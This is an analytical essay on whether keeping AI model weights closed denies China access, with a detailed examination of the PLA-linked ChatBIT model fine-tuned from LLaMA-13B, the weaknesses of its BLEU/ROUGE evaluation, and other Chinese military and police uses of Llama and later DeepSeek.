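Assuming that the theft happens at a random moment favors the case for secrecy, because a thief who already has access to the company's network could take the weights soon after training ends. If f is the average share of the model's useful life that passes before the theft, the formula becomes T(1 − p(1 − f)). For a theft at a random moment, f is one half. The table compares that case with an early theft for a model that is useful for six months.

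| Chance of theft (p) | Months of denial, theft at a random moment (f = 0.5) | Months of denial, early theft (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

If theft is certain and early, closing the model delays China's access by about 18 days, and the theft argument works. Zuckerberg had roughly this case in mind if Chavez is right that he assumes Chinese hackers are already in the system. In every other case in the table, the delay is weeks or months. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate of p or f, and the evidence that SL3 is not enough to stop China does not provide one.

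Among other simplifications, the formula treats every month as equally valuable, though a model is usually worth most when it is new. If its value falls steadily to zero over the T months, a theft that is certain to happen, but at a random time, still leaves the developer with two thirds of the benefit of denial instead of half, because the early months are the most likely to pass before the theft.

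T also depends on what else is available. If a Chinese lab is going to match the model on its own in two months, perfect security can't preserve the lead for longer than that. Zuckerberg discussed in 2026 how much such a short lead is worth. If an equally good open-weight model already exists, T is close to zero and secrecy achieves almost nothing. Chavez remarked that neither Altman in his essay nor Zuckerberg in his letter discussed China's own AI developers, which is a serious omission from both.

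The formula also understates what release gives away, at least in a country as large as China, because it accounts for one thief but not for how many people get the model. A spy agency with stolen weights would probably share them with only a few people, because a university researcher who published results from a stolen GPT-4 would expose the operation. A free download is available to that researcher, as well as to police colleges, small firms and every other government.

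The chance of theft must also vary from model to model. Spies have limited time, and a top-priority operation of the kind SL5 is meant to stop might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. China might spend that to steal the best model in the world, but it would be strange to spend it on an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, the kind PLA-linked researchers used. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weaker for the small models that most people can afford to run than for frontier models.

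The cost of running a stolen model, however, would not stop a thief for long. RAND estimated that someone with a frontier model's weights and enough suitable chips could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Finally, the formula includes only the benefits of secrecy. Start-ups, universities and allied countries also wait during those months. A government would have to weigh their loss against the delay to China before deciding that closing a model was worthwhile.

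### Poor security is partly the developer's choice

A developer can lower the chance of theft by spending money and accepting some inconvenience. Zuckerberg runs one of the companies he was describing, yet he wrote about weak security almost as if nobody could change it.

Anthropic's efforts in 2026 give an idea of what this involves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had finished their assigned tasks by early summer. These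 are fairly ordinary precautions, yet a leading lab was still putting them in place almost two years after Zuckerberg's letter.

They were also not enough, as the company's August risk report shows. Rosen thinks that to go further, labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can see, all of which would slow their research. Thiergart expects SL5 to need cooperation between companies and the government, and thinks the government's usual methods, such as security clearances, are too slow for an industry with so many foreign engineers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, put more of the blame on the companies. According to Mehta, she said the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

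So the objection that developers choose their own p is only partly right. A company can reach SL3 by itself and probably make progress on SL4, but it can't protect itself alone from a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state. Still, the theft argument works only if p is close to 1, and a developer can bring p well below that without reaching SL5, by making theft slow, risky and expensive enough that China sometimes fails or concentrates on other targets.

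RAND pointed out that once a developer has published a model, there is no value in securing its own copies. A company that plans to release its weights therefore has little reason to pay for guarding them, except during the weeks before release. If its chief executive then cites poor security as a reason for releasing models, the release policy may itself have caused part of that poor security.

Weak security is also an odd reason to publish. Mehta reported that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards protecting banks and national security information. China might well steal it, but few people would conclude that the companies should post it online, because criminals have much more use for it than start-ups and universities do. The risk of theft can lower the value of secrecy, but whether publishing is harmless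 still depends on what a technology can do and who else would use it.

### What defenders of open weights can reply

Defenders of openness have better arguments than the claim that theft is inevitable. Their best one is the marginal-risk test, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper Sexton cites. They argue that critics have to show how much more harm people could do with an open model than with closed models, search engines and other existing tools, not just that someone could misuse it.

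Kapoor and colleagues break the test into six steps. The analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences against it. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk open models add, judges how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied the framework to published studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps.

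Applied to China, the test compares what the PLA can do with a free Llama with what it could do without one, using models it might steal, models that Chinese companies build and models that other developers release. Theft is only one part of that baseline, so someone who thinks Llama was unlikely to be stolen could still accept that releasing it made little difference, if a Chinese model was just as good.

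The US Commerce Department took a similar approach in a report on open-weight models published on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. President Biden had requested the report in his executive order on AI. The department compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other technology, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government collect and assess evidence and be ready to act. The report supports Meta's policy but falls well short of endorsing the claim that secrecy is futile, since there would then be no point in preparing to impose it later.

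The marginal-risk test has its own weakness, because each developer can say that its model adds almost nothing to those already released, and many small steps can add up to a large change that no one company has to answer for. The test is harder to pass for a developer that releases first. TIME reported Meta's claim that the largest Llama 3.1 was the first open model to reach the frontier. If that was true, nobody could download anything as good the day before, and the marginal effect of the release was about as large as such an effect can be.

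Zuckerberg's point about allies is fairly sound. Closing a model keeps its weights from laboratories in Toronto and Seoul as well as Beijing, and the allied laboratories won't steal them. He overstated what allies lose, since start-ups and universities can use a closed model through an API, and many do. But they have to accept the owner's prices and rules and send their data to its computers. Sexton gave the example of Apple, which, despite its privacy concerns, had to arrange for OpenAI's servers to process the questions iPhone users put to ChatGPT through Siri. A hospital or a foreign ministry might refuse those terms. Altman's proposal, as Chavez described it, was to share AI generously within a coalition of democracies while keeping the most advanced systems from China. If it worked, allies would lose less, but each additional partner that held the weights would give thieves another place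 to steal them from.

Defenders of open release can also argue that it lets everyone know what their opponents have. American agencies can download the same Llama file as China, measure what it can do and test their defences against it, whereas they may prepare for the wrong threat if China secretly steals a closed model. In his letter Zuckerberg added that governments and large institutions could keep ahead of attackers who have the same models but less computing power. That may be true of criminals, but it doesn't apply to China, which has a great deal of computing power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected in TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

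An American analyst who has Llama knows what the PLA started with, but may not know what the PLA's version can do. Fine-tuning on military data can change what a model is good at, and the PLA need not publish the result. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers described it in a paper.

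## How PLA-linked researchers built ChatBIT from LLaMA-13B

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in seven pages how the researchers made ChatBIT. It appeared in June 2024 in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and seems to have drawn little attention abroad until 1 November, when Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation both reported on it. The two reports were not independent, because both relied on the paper for their information about ChatBIT, and Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the foundation who studies Chinese technology, wrote its report and gave Reuters expert comment.

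Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and a fourth worked at Minzu University of China. Both are civilian universities, though the Beijing institute has long had ties to the arms industry. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at AMS, Geng at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The Jamestown Foundation credited ChatBIT to "researchers from AMS", which leaves out the four university researchers. The model was probably named after the Beijing institute, usually abbreviated in English as BIT. The only grant in the paper's record came from Beijing's municipal science foundation, a civilian fund. "PLA-linked" is still a fair description, given the two AMS authors, the military journal and the stated military purpose.

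### Training on 100,000 dialogues

Open-source intelligence is information that analysts gather from public material such as news reports, social media and technical papers. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could answer analysts' questions about this material. They complained that existing language models hallucinate badly, producing plausible but false statements, so the military could not use their answers directly.

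To address this, the researchers trained a model on the subject. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and made them into a dataset on military intelligence. Reuters called these "military dialogue records", which might wrongly suggest recordings of soldiers talking. The Jamestown Foundation also mentioned Chinese datasets built from classified documents, but its source for that was a paper on policing.

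The team then fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on the dialogues. In the standard method, the developer takes a question x and a recorded answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Each P is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the recorded answer, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. L falls as the model becomes more likely to write that answer. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, so if some of the 100,000 dialogues contained mistakes, training would have made ChatBIT more likely to repeat them. The Jamestown Foundation cited the ChatBIT paper in describing LoRA, so the team probably used that technique.

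Pomfret and Pang could not confirm how much computing power ChatBIT needed, but a similar project gives a rough idea. In March 2023, American university researchers and their colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group's announcement of its chatbot, reports that this took a day on eight processors and cost about $300. At the same price per record, training ChatBIT would have cost about $430. The Vicuna run used at most 192 processor-hours, while Meta had used 135,000 to train the original LLaMA-13B. If ChatBIT was similar, Meta did well over 99 percent of the computing behind it.

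Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, dismissed 100,000 records as a drop in the ocean, but the Vicuna group had changed LLaMA's behavior a great deal by fine-tuning it on fewer. It is less certain how much such training adds to a model's expertise. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), which describes a similar effort for the US Army, claims only that a fine-tuned model will know more about its field and may do better on tasks in that field.

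### What BLEU and ROUGE measure

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B on questions of military knowledge. They scored the answers with four standard measures, and ChatBIT did better on all of them.

| Measure | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.3909 |
| ROUGE-1 | 3.2079 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.2562 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.5939 |

All four metrics compare a model's answer with a reference answer and count the words they share. BLEU was developed to evaluate machine translation, and ROUGE to evaluate automatic summaries.

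ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 is the same for pairs of neighbouring words. For ROUGE-L, the program finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference. (Many programs combine these figures with the share of the model's own words that match.)

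BLEU starts from the model's answer. It uses p₁, the share of the answer's single words that appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄, the same shares for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty that lowers the score of an answer shorter than the reference. Otherwise, it equals 1. Researchers usually multiply all these scores by 100.

Suppose the reference answer is "the new missile has a range of 300 kilometres". One model wrongly answers "the new missile has a range of 900 kilometres", and another correctly answers "it can hit targets 300 kilometres away".

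The false answer shares eight of its nine words with the reference, as well as six of its eight word pairs, five of its seven three-word runs and four of its six four-word runs. Its BLEU score is therefore (8/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6)^(1/4), or 0.751. The true answer shares only "300 kilometres" with the reference. It has no matching three-word run, so p₃ is zero and so is its BLEU score.

| Measure | False answer | True answer |
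|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75.1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 88.9 | 22.2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 88.9 | 22.2 |

The false answer scores more than 60 points higher on every measure, although an analyst who relied on it would get the missile's range wrong by a factor of three. This example is extreme, and BLEU and ROUGE have some value because, over many questions, good answers probably share more words with the references than bad ones. But ChatBIT led by only two or three points, and a gap that small could easily come from something other than accuracy.

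Style may explain some of ChatBIT's advantage over Vicuna. Fine-tuning trains a model to match the length and phrasing of its training answers as well as their content. If the team took its test questions from the same collection as its training dialogues, which is common practice, ChatBIT had been trained on the kind of answer that scored well on the test and Vicuna had not. That training could have raised ChatBIT's score by a few points without improving its knowledge of military affairs.

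The size of the lead is also hard to interpret. If the team calculated ROUGE-1 in the simple way described above, ChatBIT's answers contained about three more of every hundred words in the reference answers than the other model's did. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so researchers must choose whether to count characters or words, and the choice affects the scores. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues give only the differences between the two models' scores. A 2.4-point rise in BLEU is a much larger relative improvement from a score of 5 than from a score of 50.

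Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT provides more accurate and reliable information. The four scores don't establish this, because none of them detects hallucination, the problem the researchers had set out to fix. Someone who knows the subject has to check the claims in each answer and count the false ones to measure it.

The Jamestown Foundation described two sample answers from the paper that come closer to such a check. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. The other question was how to evaluate weapons systems, and ChatBIT answered in depth while Vicuna's answer was superficial. But the developers selected both examples, and an analyst could have found the first answer on the laboratory's website.

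### A weak opponent in Chinese

Vicuna-13B also started from LLaMA-13B, so comparing it with ChatBIT mostly shows the effect of their different fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't show whether LLaMA-13B was a good base for a Chinese military tool, and there are strong reasons to doubt that it was.

Most of LLaMA's training text was in English. Touvron and colleagues included Wikipedia in 20 languages, but all 20 use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. The software that splits text into tokens was also poorly suited to Chinese. It breaks any character missing from its vocabulary into bytes, which for most Chinese characters means three tokens instead of one. Unless ChatBIT's makers extended the vocabulary, long Chinese documents would have quickly reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

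Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, published test results that show how much this mattered. C-Eval and CMMLU are sets of exam questions in Chinese, and MMLU is a similar set in English. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | C-Eval (Chinese) | CMMLU (Chinese) | MMLU (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 28.5 | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 32.8 | 36.3 | 52.0 |
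| Llama 2 13B | 35.8 | 38.0 | 55.1 |
| Baichuan-13B-Base | 52.4 | 55.3 | 51.6 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Base | 58.1 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.1 | 54.1 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 83.9 |

On C-Eval, LLaMA-13B scored only 3.5 points better than guessing, and Vicuna-13B wasn't much better. Baichuan's first 13B model scored 24 points higher than LLaMA-13B. Baichuan had an obvious interest in making its own models look good, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. XVERSE-13B, from another Chinese developer, scored 53.7 in the same tests.

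These figures show that ChatBIT beat a model that was bad at Chinese exams. They do not measure ChatBIT itself, whose Chinese must have improved with fine-tuning. Anyone could download Baichuan 2 by the end of 2023, months before the ChatBIT paper came out. The obvious experiment would have been to fine-tune it on the same 100,000 dialogues and compare the results, but Zhang and colleagues name only Vicuna as a rival in their abstract. Another Chinese base model would also have been practical. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) described MilChat, an offline assistant for questions about enemy equipment, built by applying LoRA to a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

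The team may have chosen LLaMA-13B simply because they started early. In the spring of 2023, LLaMA was the natural choice for building a chatbot cheaply, and the best Chinese models of that size came out later that year.

### Where the "90 percent" came from

Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters that ChatBIT had outperformed "some other AI models that were roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known advanced model. The 90 percent figure comes from the launch of Vicuna in March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper, and compared Vicuna with ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. A reader of the Reuters story could easily have concluded that ChatBIT itself was about 90 percent as good as GPT-4.

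The Vicuna group had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, such as role-play and coding, and chose ten from each. For each question, the group showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers and asked it to mark each out of ten. A chatbot's highest possible total was 800.

| Vicuna-13B's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
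| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim that Vicuna had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row. LMSYS attached an asterisk to the figure and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at grading code and mathematics.

Another weakness of the table is that Vicuna's total ranges from 638 to 704 depending on which chatbot it was compared with, although the questions stayed the same. This 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 evidently scored each answer partly by comparison with the one next to it. Vicuna had also trained on ChatGPT's conversations, so it was likely to sound like ChatGPT even when its answers were less accurate. In Baichuan's results for MMLU, where sounding right doesn't raise the score, Vicuna-13B's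 score was 76 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 62 percent of GPT-4's.

The group soon moved to better methods. By June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) was ranking chatbots by 42,000 anonymous votes from people who had compared the chatbots' answers, and by scores on MMLU and a harder set of questions that GPT-4 marked.

The Jamestown Foundation reported that Vicuna had "allegedly" reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. In fact, the figure compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was the judge. The mistake is understandable, since the headline of the original announcement described a chatbot "Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". But the free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The foundation also credited Vicuna to Stanford alone, though the group behind it had members at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and other universities.

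The correct figure, 92 percent, is Vicuna's score as a share of ChatGPT's on 80 general questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. ChatBIT then beat Vicuna by a few points of word overlap on military questions. The two tests used different tasks and scales, so their results can't show how ChatBIT compares with any OpenAI model.

### Which Llama the team used

Surviving copies of the Reuters story differ, so Reuters seems to have noticed that the model and the release date in the first version did not match. In what is probably the second version, Pomfret and Pang dropped the date but still wrote "an earlier Llama 2 13B". In what appears to be the last version, they wrote "an earlier Llama 13B", which is right.

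By then the error had spread to GZERO Media, which reported that Llama 2 had first come out in February 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024), published on the day of the Reuters report, correctly identified the base as a first-generation model and explained how Llama 2 differed.

The best evidence that ChatBIT was built from the first generation of LLaMA is the paper itself, in which Zhang and colleagues name "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and English abstracts, using Meta's capitalization for that generation. The one trillion training tokens that the Jamestown Foundation cited also fit that model, because Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion, as *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) noted. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a later American analysis of Chinese military intelligence, also names Llama 13B. Researchers sometimes use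 the name LLaMA loosely, so a small doubt remains, but the only evidence for Llama 2 is confused news reports.

The correction makes ChatBIT's starting point look weaker, because Llama 2 13B outscored LLaMA-13B on all six tests that Baichuan reported, by more than 7 points on C-Eval and almost 9 on MMLU. The correction also means the team used the model that had leaked. LLaMA-13B was 16 months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared, and Fortune (2024) described the 13B model as "far from cutting-edge".

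### From a research paper to a system in service

It is unknown whether anyone in the PLA has used ChatBIT for real work. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not specify whether it had gone into service. The researchers wrote that they would explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making "in the future".

Later accounts made stronger claims about ChatBIT. The Jamestown Foundation reported that AMS experts considered its performance a demonstration of its "readiness for deployment" in answering military questions, analysing situations and supporting operations. The following year, *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) stated that the military model "has been utilized" for open-source intelligence and for simplifying military communication. Neither Reuters nor the Jamestown Foundation had identified a military unit using it.

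A test on prepared questions is also a poor guide to performance in an operation, where information is recent, incomplete and sometimes deliberately false. Most of LLaMA's web text dates from 2017 to 2020, and its copy of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022. Any information ChatBIT had about later events had to come from the 100,000 dialogues or from newer documents that an analyst supplied with the question. Haver, who works for the security company Recorded Future, summarised an August 2024 article in the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that likened large models to encyclopedias and argued that they cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. Haver also warned that organisations developing such tools are likely to exaggerate how well the tools work.

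Cheung told Reuters that the paper was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been "systematically researching and trying to leverage" models like Meta's for military purposes. The flaws in ChatBIT's evaluation do not weaken this claim, because it concerns what the PLA was attempting. Two AMS researchers had co-authored a paper in a military journal on adapting Llama for military use. Cheung could also cite papers from the aviation industry, a weapons maker and the police to support the word "systematically".

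Cheung went further in the Jamestown Foundation's report, concluding that adaptations of Llama "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". The ChatBIT paper does not support that, because a lead of a few points over Vicuna does not show that ChatBIT helps an intelligence analyst, let alone that it strengthens the PLA.

The AMS researchers kept working on the problem. In December 2024 Geng's research centre applied for a patent on a method for turning English-language websites into news briefs in Chinese, with Geng as the first-named inventor. The method again involves fine-tuning a general model for open-source intelligence. According to Haver, the application mentions Llama as one of several possible models, along with Chinese ones from Alibaba, Zhipu and Baichuan. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported that Cheung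 had analysed more than 60 Chinese papers for a Reuters investigation that focused on distillation, including from closed American models.

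## Other Chinese military and police uses, and what Llama added

ChatBIT got most of the attention in November 2024, but the Jamestown Foundation also described work with Llama by an aircraft maker, an arms maker and police researchers. It put this work under the heading "Llama-Based Models Deployed for Predictive Policing and Electronic Warfare". "Deployed" is too strong, because Jamestown cited research papers and named no military unit or police station that relied on Llama.

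### Three studies from 2024

The most specific result came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state company that builds most of the PLA's aircraft. In October 2024, Peng Haojie and three co-authors published a study of how an aircraft in air combat might jam enemy radar to protect itself. In their computer simulation, a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to maximize a reward score, made the moment-to-moment decisions, while Llama 2 adjusted the general approach. The Jamestown Foundation reported that this combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent.

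A reward score is the number of points the agent collects under rules the researchers set, so a 25 percent rise doesn't mean that 25 percent more aircraft would survive. The percentage also depends on where the researchers set zero. Suppose an agent averages 80 points per simulated fight without a language model and 100 with one, a gain of 25 percent. Adding a flat 100 points to every fight would give the agent no reason to behave differently, but the scores would become 180 and 200, a gain of 11 percent. The Jamestown Foundation reported no comparison with another language model, so the result doesn't show that Llama 2 did the job better than a Chinese model would have.

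Press accounts made the work sound closer to the battlefield. *Electronic Warfare Drones Enhanced with AI Power*, from the security news site iHLS, described a language model for drones that could adjust jamming up to ten times a second and make better decisions than experienced specialists. The article did not mention Llama, but it very probably described the same study, since it gave the same journal and month and named AVIC and its Chengdu design institute. It also reported experts' warnings about hardware limits and security. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* added that the project was still in testing.

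Researchers at an institute of the China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), a state-owned arms maker under American sanctions, explored using Llama 2 for computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles that fill out a training exercise. They wanted these forces to react to the terrain and the opponent's actions. Their paper, presented at a systems engineering conference in August 2024, included a diagram of a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The Jamestown Foundation gave no test results for the work and wrote only that the approach could "potentially" improve PLA training. Defense One (2025) reported that the PLA aims to use language models to produce realistic exercises with a fraction of the time and manpower they take today.

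The police work is the vaguest of the three. In August 2024 Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang wrote about the police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, for the journal of Zhejiang Police College. The Jamestown Foundation cited their article and another paper from June 2024 as suggesting that Llama could summarise incident reports, classify events and help officers decide which to deal with first. More intrusively, it might search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records for signs of trouble. The foundation wrote that this would help officers "in theory" and that such techniques were still being studied in Yueqing. It gave no figures for accuracy or for how often the model would wrongly identify someone. Pomfret and Pang also mentioned a June paper on Llama and "intelligence policing", which is probably the other paper the foundation cited.

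### Patents, products and purchases

Research papers show what somebody tried, but patent applications and purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA and its suppliers planned to use. Haver collected both for Recorded Future's June 2025 report on military intelligence. Haver judged that the PLA and its suppliers had "very likely" built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, the international project behind the open-weight model BLOOM. The same judgment covered Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua.

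Llama appears in several of the patent applications. In October 2024 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on using language models to process satellite imagery, and the application repeatedly refers to Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 for programming. A month earlier, an AMS institute filed an application on summarising open-source intelligence that mentions about a dozen models, including Llama, GPT-4, Claude and Tsinghua and Zhipu's ChatGLM. The list also includes Gopher and Chinchilla, which the institute can't have been running because Google DeepMind never released them to the public. A model's name in a patent application is therefore weak evidence that anybody used it.

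In the autumn of 2024, NORINCO's Ordnance Science and Research Academy applied for a patent on a military model based on ChatGLM rather than Llama. The model would help with every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation, and its training data would include reports from human sources and intercepted signals. The academy applied only about two months after the NORINCO researchers had presented their work with Llama 2.

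DataExa, a company that sells intelligence software to the PLA, offers what it calls China's first military large model, Tianji. In October 2023 DataExa announced that the platform behind Tianji included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. It isn't clear that Tianji ever relied mainly on Llama. A promotional video the next month showed ChatGLM running the intelligence chatbot, and in September 2024 the company applied for a patent on fine-tuning a military model from Alibaba's Qwen. DataExa claims that Tianji serves more than 70 military uses. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists it only as "released" in a table comparing the maturity of military AI systems. The paper comes from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force.

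The table below sorts the main cases by how far they had got, according to public evidence.

| Organisation | Purpose | Model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC | Radar jamming | Llama 2 | Simulation |
| NORINCO institute | Simulated forces | Llama 2 70B | Conference paper |
| Yueqing police | Reports and prioritising | Llama | Under study |
| National University of Defense Technology | Satellite imagery | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | Patent application |
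| NORINCO's ordnance academy | Intelligence | ChatGLM | Patent granted May 2025 |
| DataExa | Intelligence and planning | ChatGLM, Llama, BLOOM | Product on offer |
| TRS | Open-source intelligence | DeepSeek | Product with PLA customers, according to TRS |

The intelligence model from TRS, the supplier in the last row, comes closest to a system in service. In its annual report for 2024, TRS named the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the model's apparent customers. Haver reports that TRS adopted a DeepSeek model as the base of its main product in April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek became widely known outside the industry. Haver did not check technical claims like this one.

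Haver also found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military purchasing records, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three were likely purchases, or attempted purchases, for intelligence work, and Haver did not connect any of them with Llama. One was for a system to spot disease outbreaks. In another, a state shipbuilder's research institute sought a tool that worked with an "OpenAI interface". Haver inferred that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but the phrase may not refer to that, since many other developers copy the format of OpenAI's API so that customers can switch easily.

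### The move to DeepSeek

The purchasing records changed quickly in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, the following month. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the records, the earliest from February. The count included some documents more than once, so the number of purchases was lower, but DeepSeek still came up much more often than ChatGLM or Qwen. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

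A tender shows that a unit wanted a product, but not that the unit received it or that it worked. Some of the other reports about DeepSeek are no stronger as evidence. SOFX's *China Uses DeepSeek AI to Advance Warplane Development, Says Report* (2025) repeated a South China Morning Post claim that DeepSeek was helping to design China's most advanced fighters. The designer it cited, Wang Yongqing of the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, had reportedly described "in-depth research" into language models, a more modest claim.

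Some teams had preferred Chinese models from the beginning, so the PLA did not simply use Llama until DeepSeek replaced it. The best evidence is a test in *Aiwu Large Model+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues (2024) at the same paramilitary university. They were building an assistant for commanders that had to work on a closed network, so they ran LLaMA-7B and two small models from Tsinghua and Zhipu, GLM-6B and GLM3-6B, on two graphics processors with no outside connection. In their example, the system had to respond to an earthquake by finding nearby rescue forces, working out their routes and writing up a plan.

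Cui and colleagues rated all three models usable for picking out names, places and tasks from an order. They marked LLaMA-7B down because it wrote plans in weak Chinese and was under American control. They chose GLM-6B and later moved to GLM3-6B. They also tried larger Chinese models over the internet, but military questions could trigger those services' content filters. They therefore needed a model they could run on their own machines, and a Chinese one met that need.

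The comparison has flaws. Cui and colleagues gave verdicts such as "usable" instead of scores. LLaMA also started at a disadvantage, because GLM-6B had been tuned for Chinese conversation and the original LLaMA-7B had not been tuned for conversation. The test may also have justified a decision the team had already made, since Gao and colleagues wrote that Aiwu had won a defence competition in August 2023. But that date makes the case more useful as evidence about timing, because it means a Chinese paramilitary team was showing a language-model system within six months of the first LLaMA's release. The published version of that system did not depend on Meta.

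The Jamestown Foundation cited this paper twice, once for Aiwu itself and once for Llama's lack of Chinese training data. It did not mention that the researchers had tested a Llama model and picked a Chinese one. That omission matters because the foundation called Llama "a preferred model" for military and security work in China.

Publication dates also make it hard to tell when teams switched models. AVIC's paper appeared 15 months after the release of Llama 2. *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025), on writing military news and official documents, used Tsinghua's ChatGLM2-6B, which was by then about two years old. Military researchers seem to keep whatever model they started with. Papers from 2024 therefore mostly reflect choices made in 2023 or early 2024, when Llama and several Chinese models were all in use. By 2025 Chinese models dominated the purchasing records.

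The public evidence from 2026 had even less to do with Llama. That year's Reuters investigation focused on distillation. MiGFlug's *The J-36’s Designers Have a Warning About AI* described a June 2026 paper in which engineers at AVIC's Chengdu institute warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong. ChatBIT's developers had complained about the same fault two years earlier.

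### How much the Chinese models owe to Llama

Switching to a Chinese model did not always end reliance on Llama. Judging whether it did requires distinguishing a model's architecture from its weights. The architecture is the model's design, including the number of layers, the size of the matrices and the operations performed with them. A developer can copy an architecture from a published paper but must still pay for all of the training.

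Most of the well-known Chinese models of 2023 borrowed Llama's architecture. The clearest case is Yi, from 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China. In November 2023 an outside developer pointed out that Yi used Llama's architecture with two components renamed. 01.AI apologised and restored Meta's names, but said it had trained the weights from scratch. The model's dimensions support this, because Yi-34B has 60 layers and Meta had released no Llama with the same dimensions. Using Llama's architecture also let people run Yi with software already written for Llama.

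| Model | Developer | Weights first released | Parameters (billions) | What it took from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
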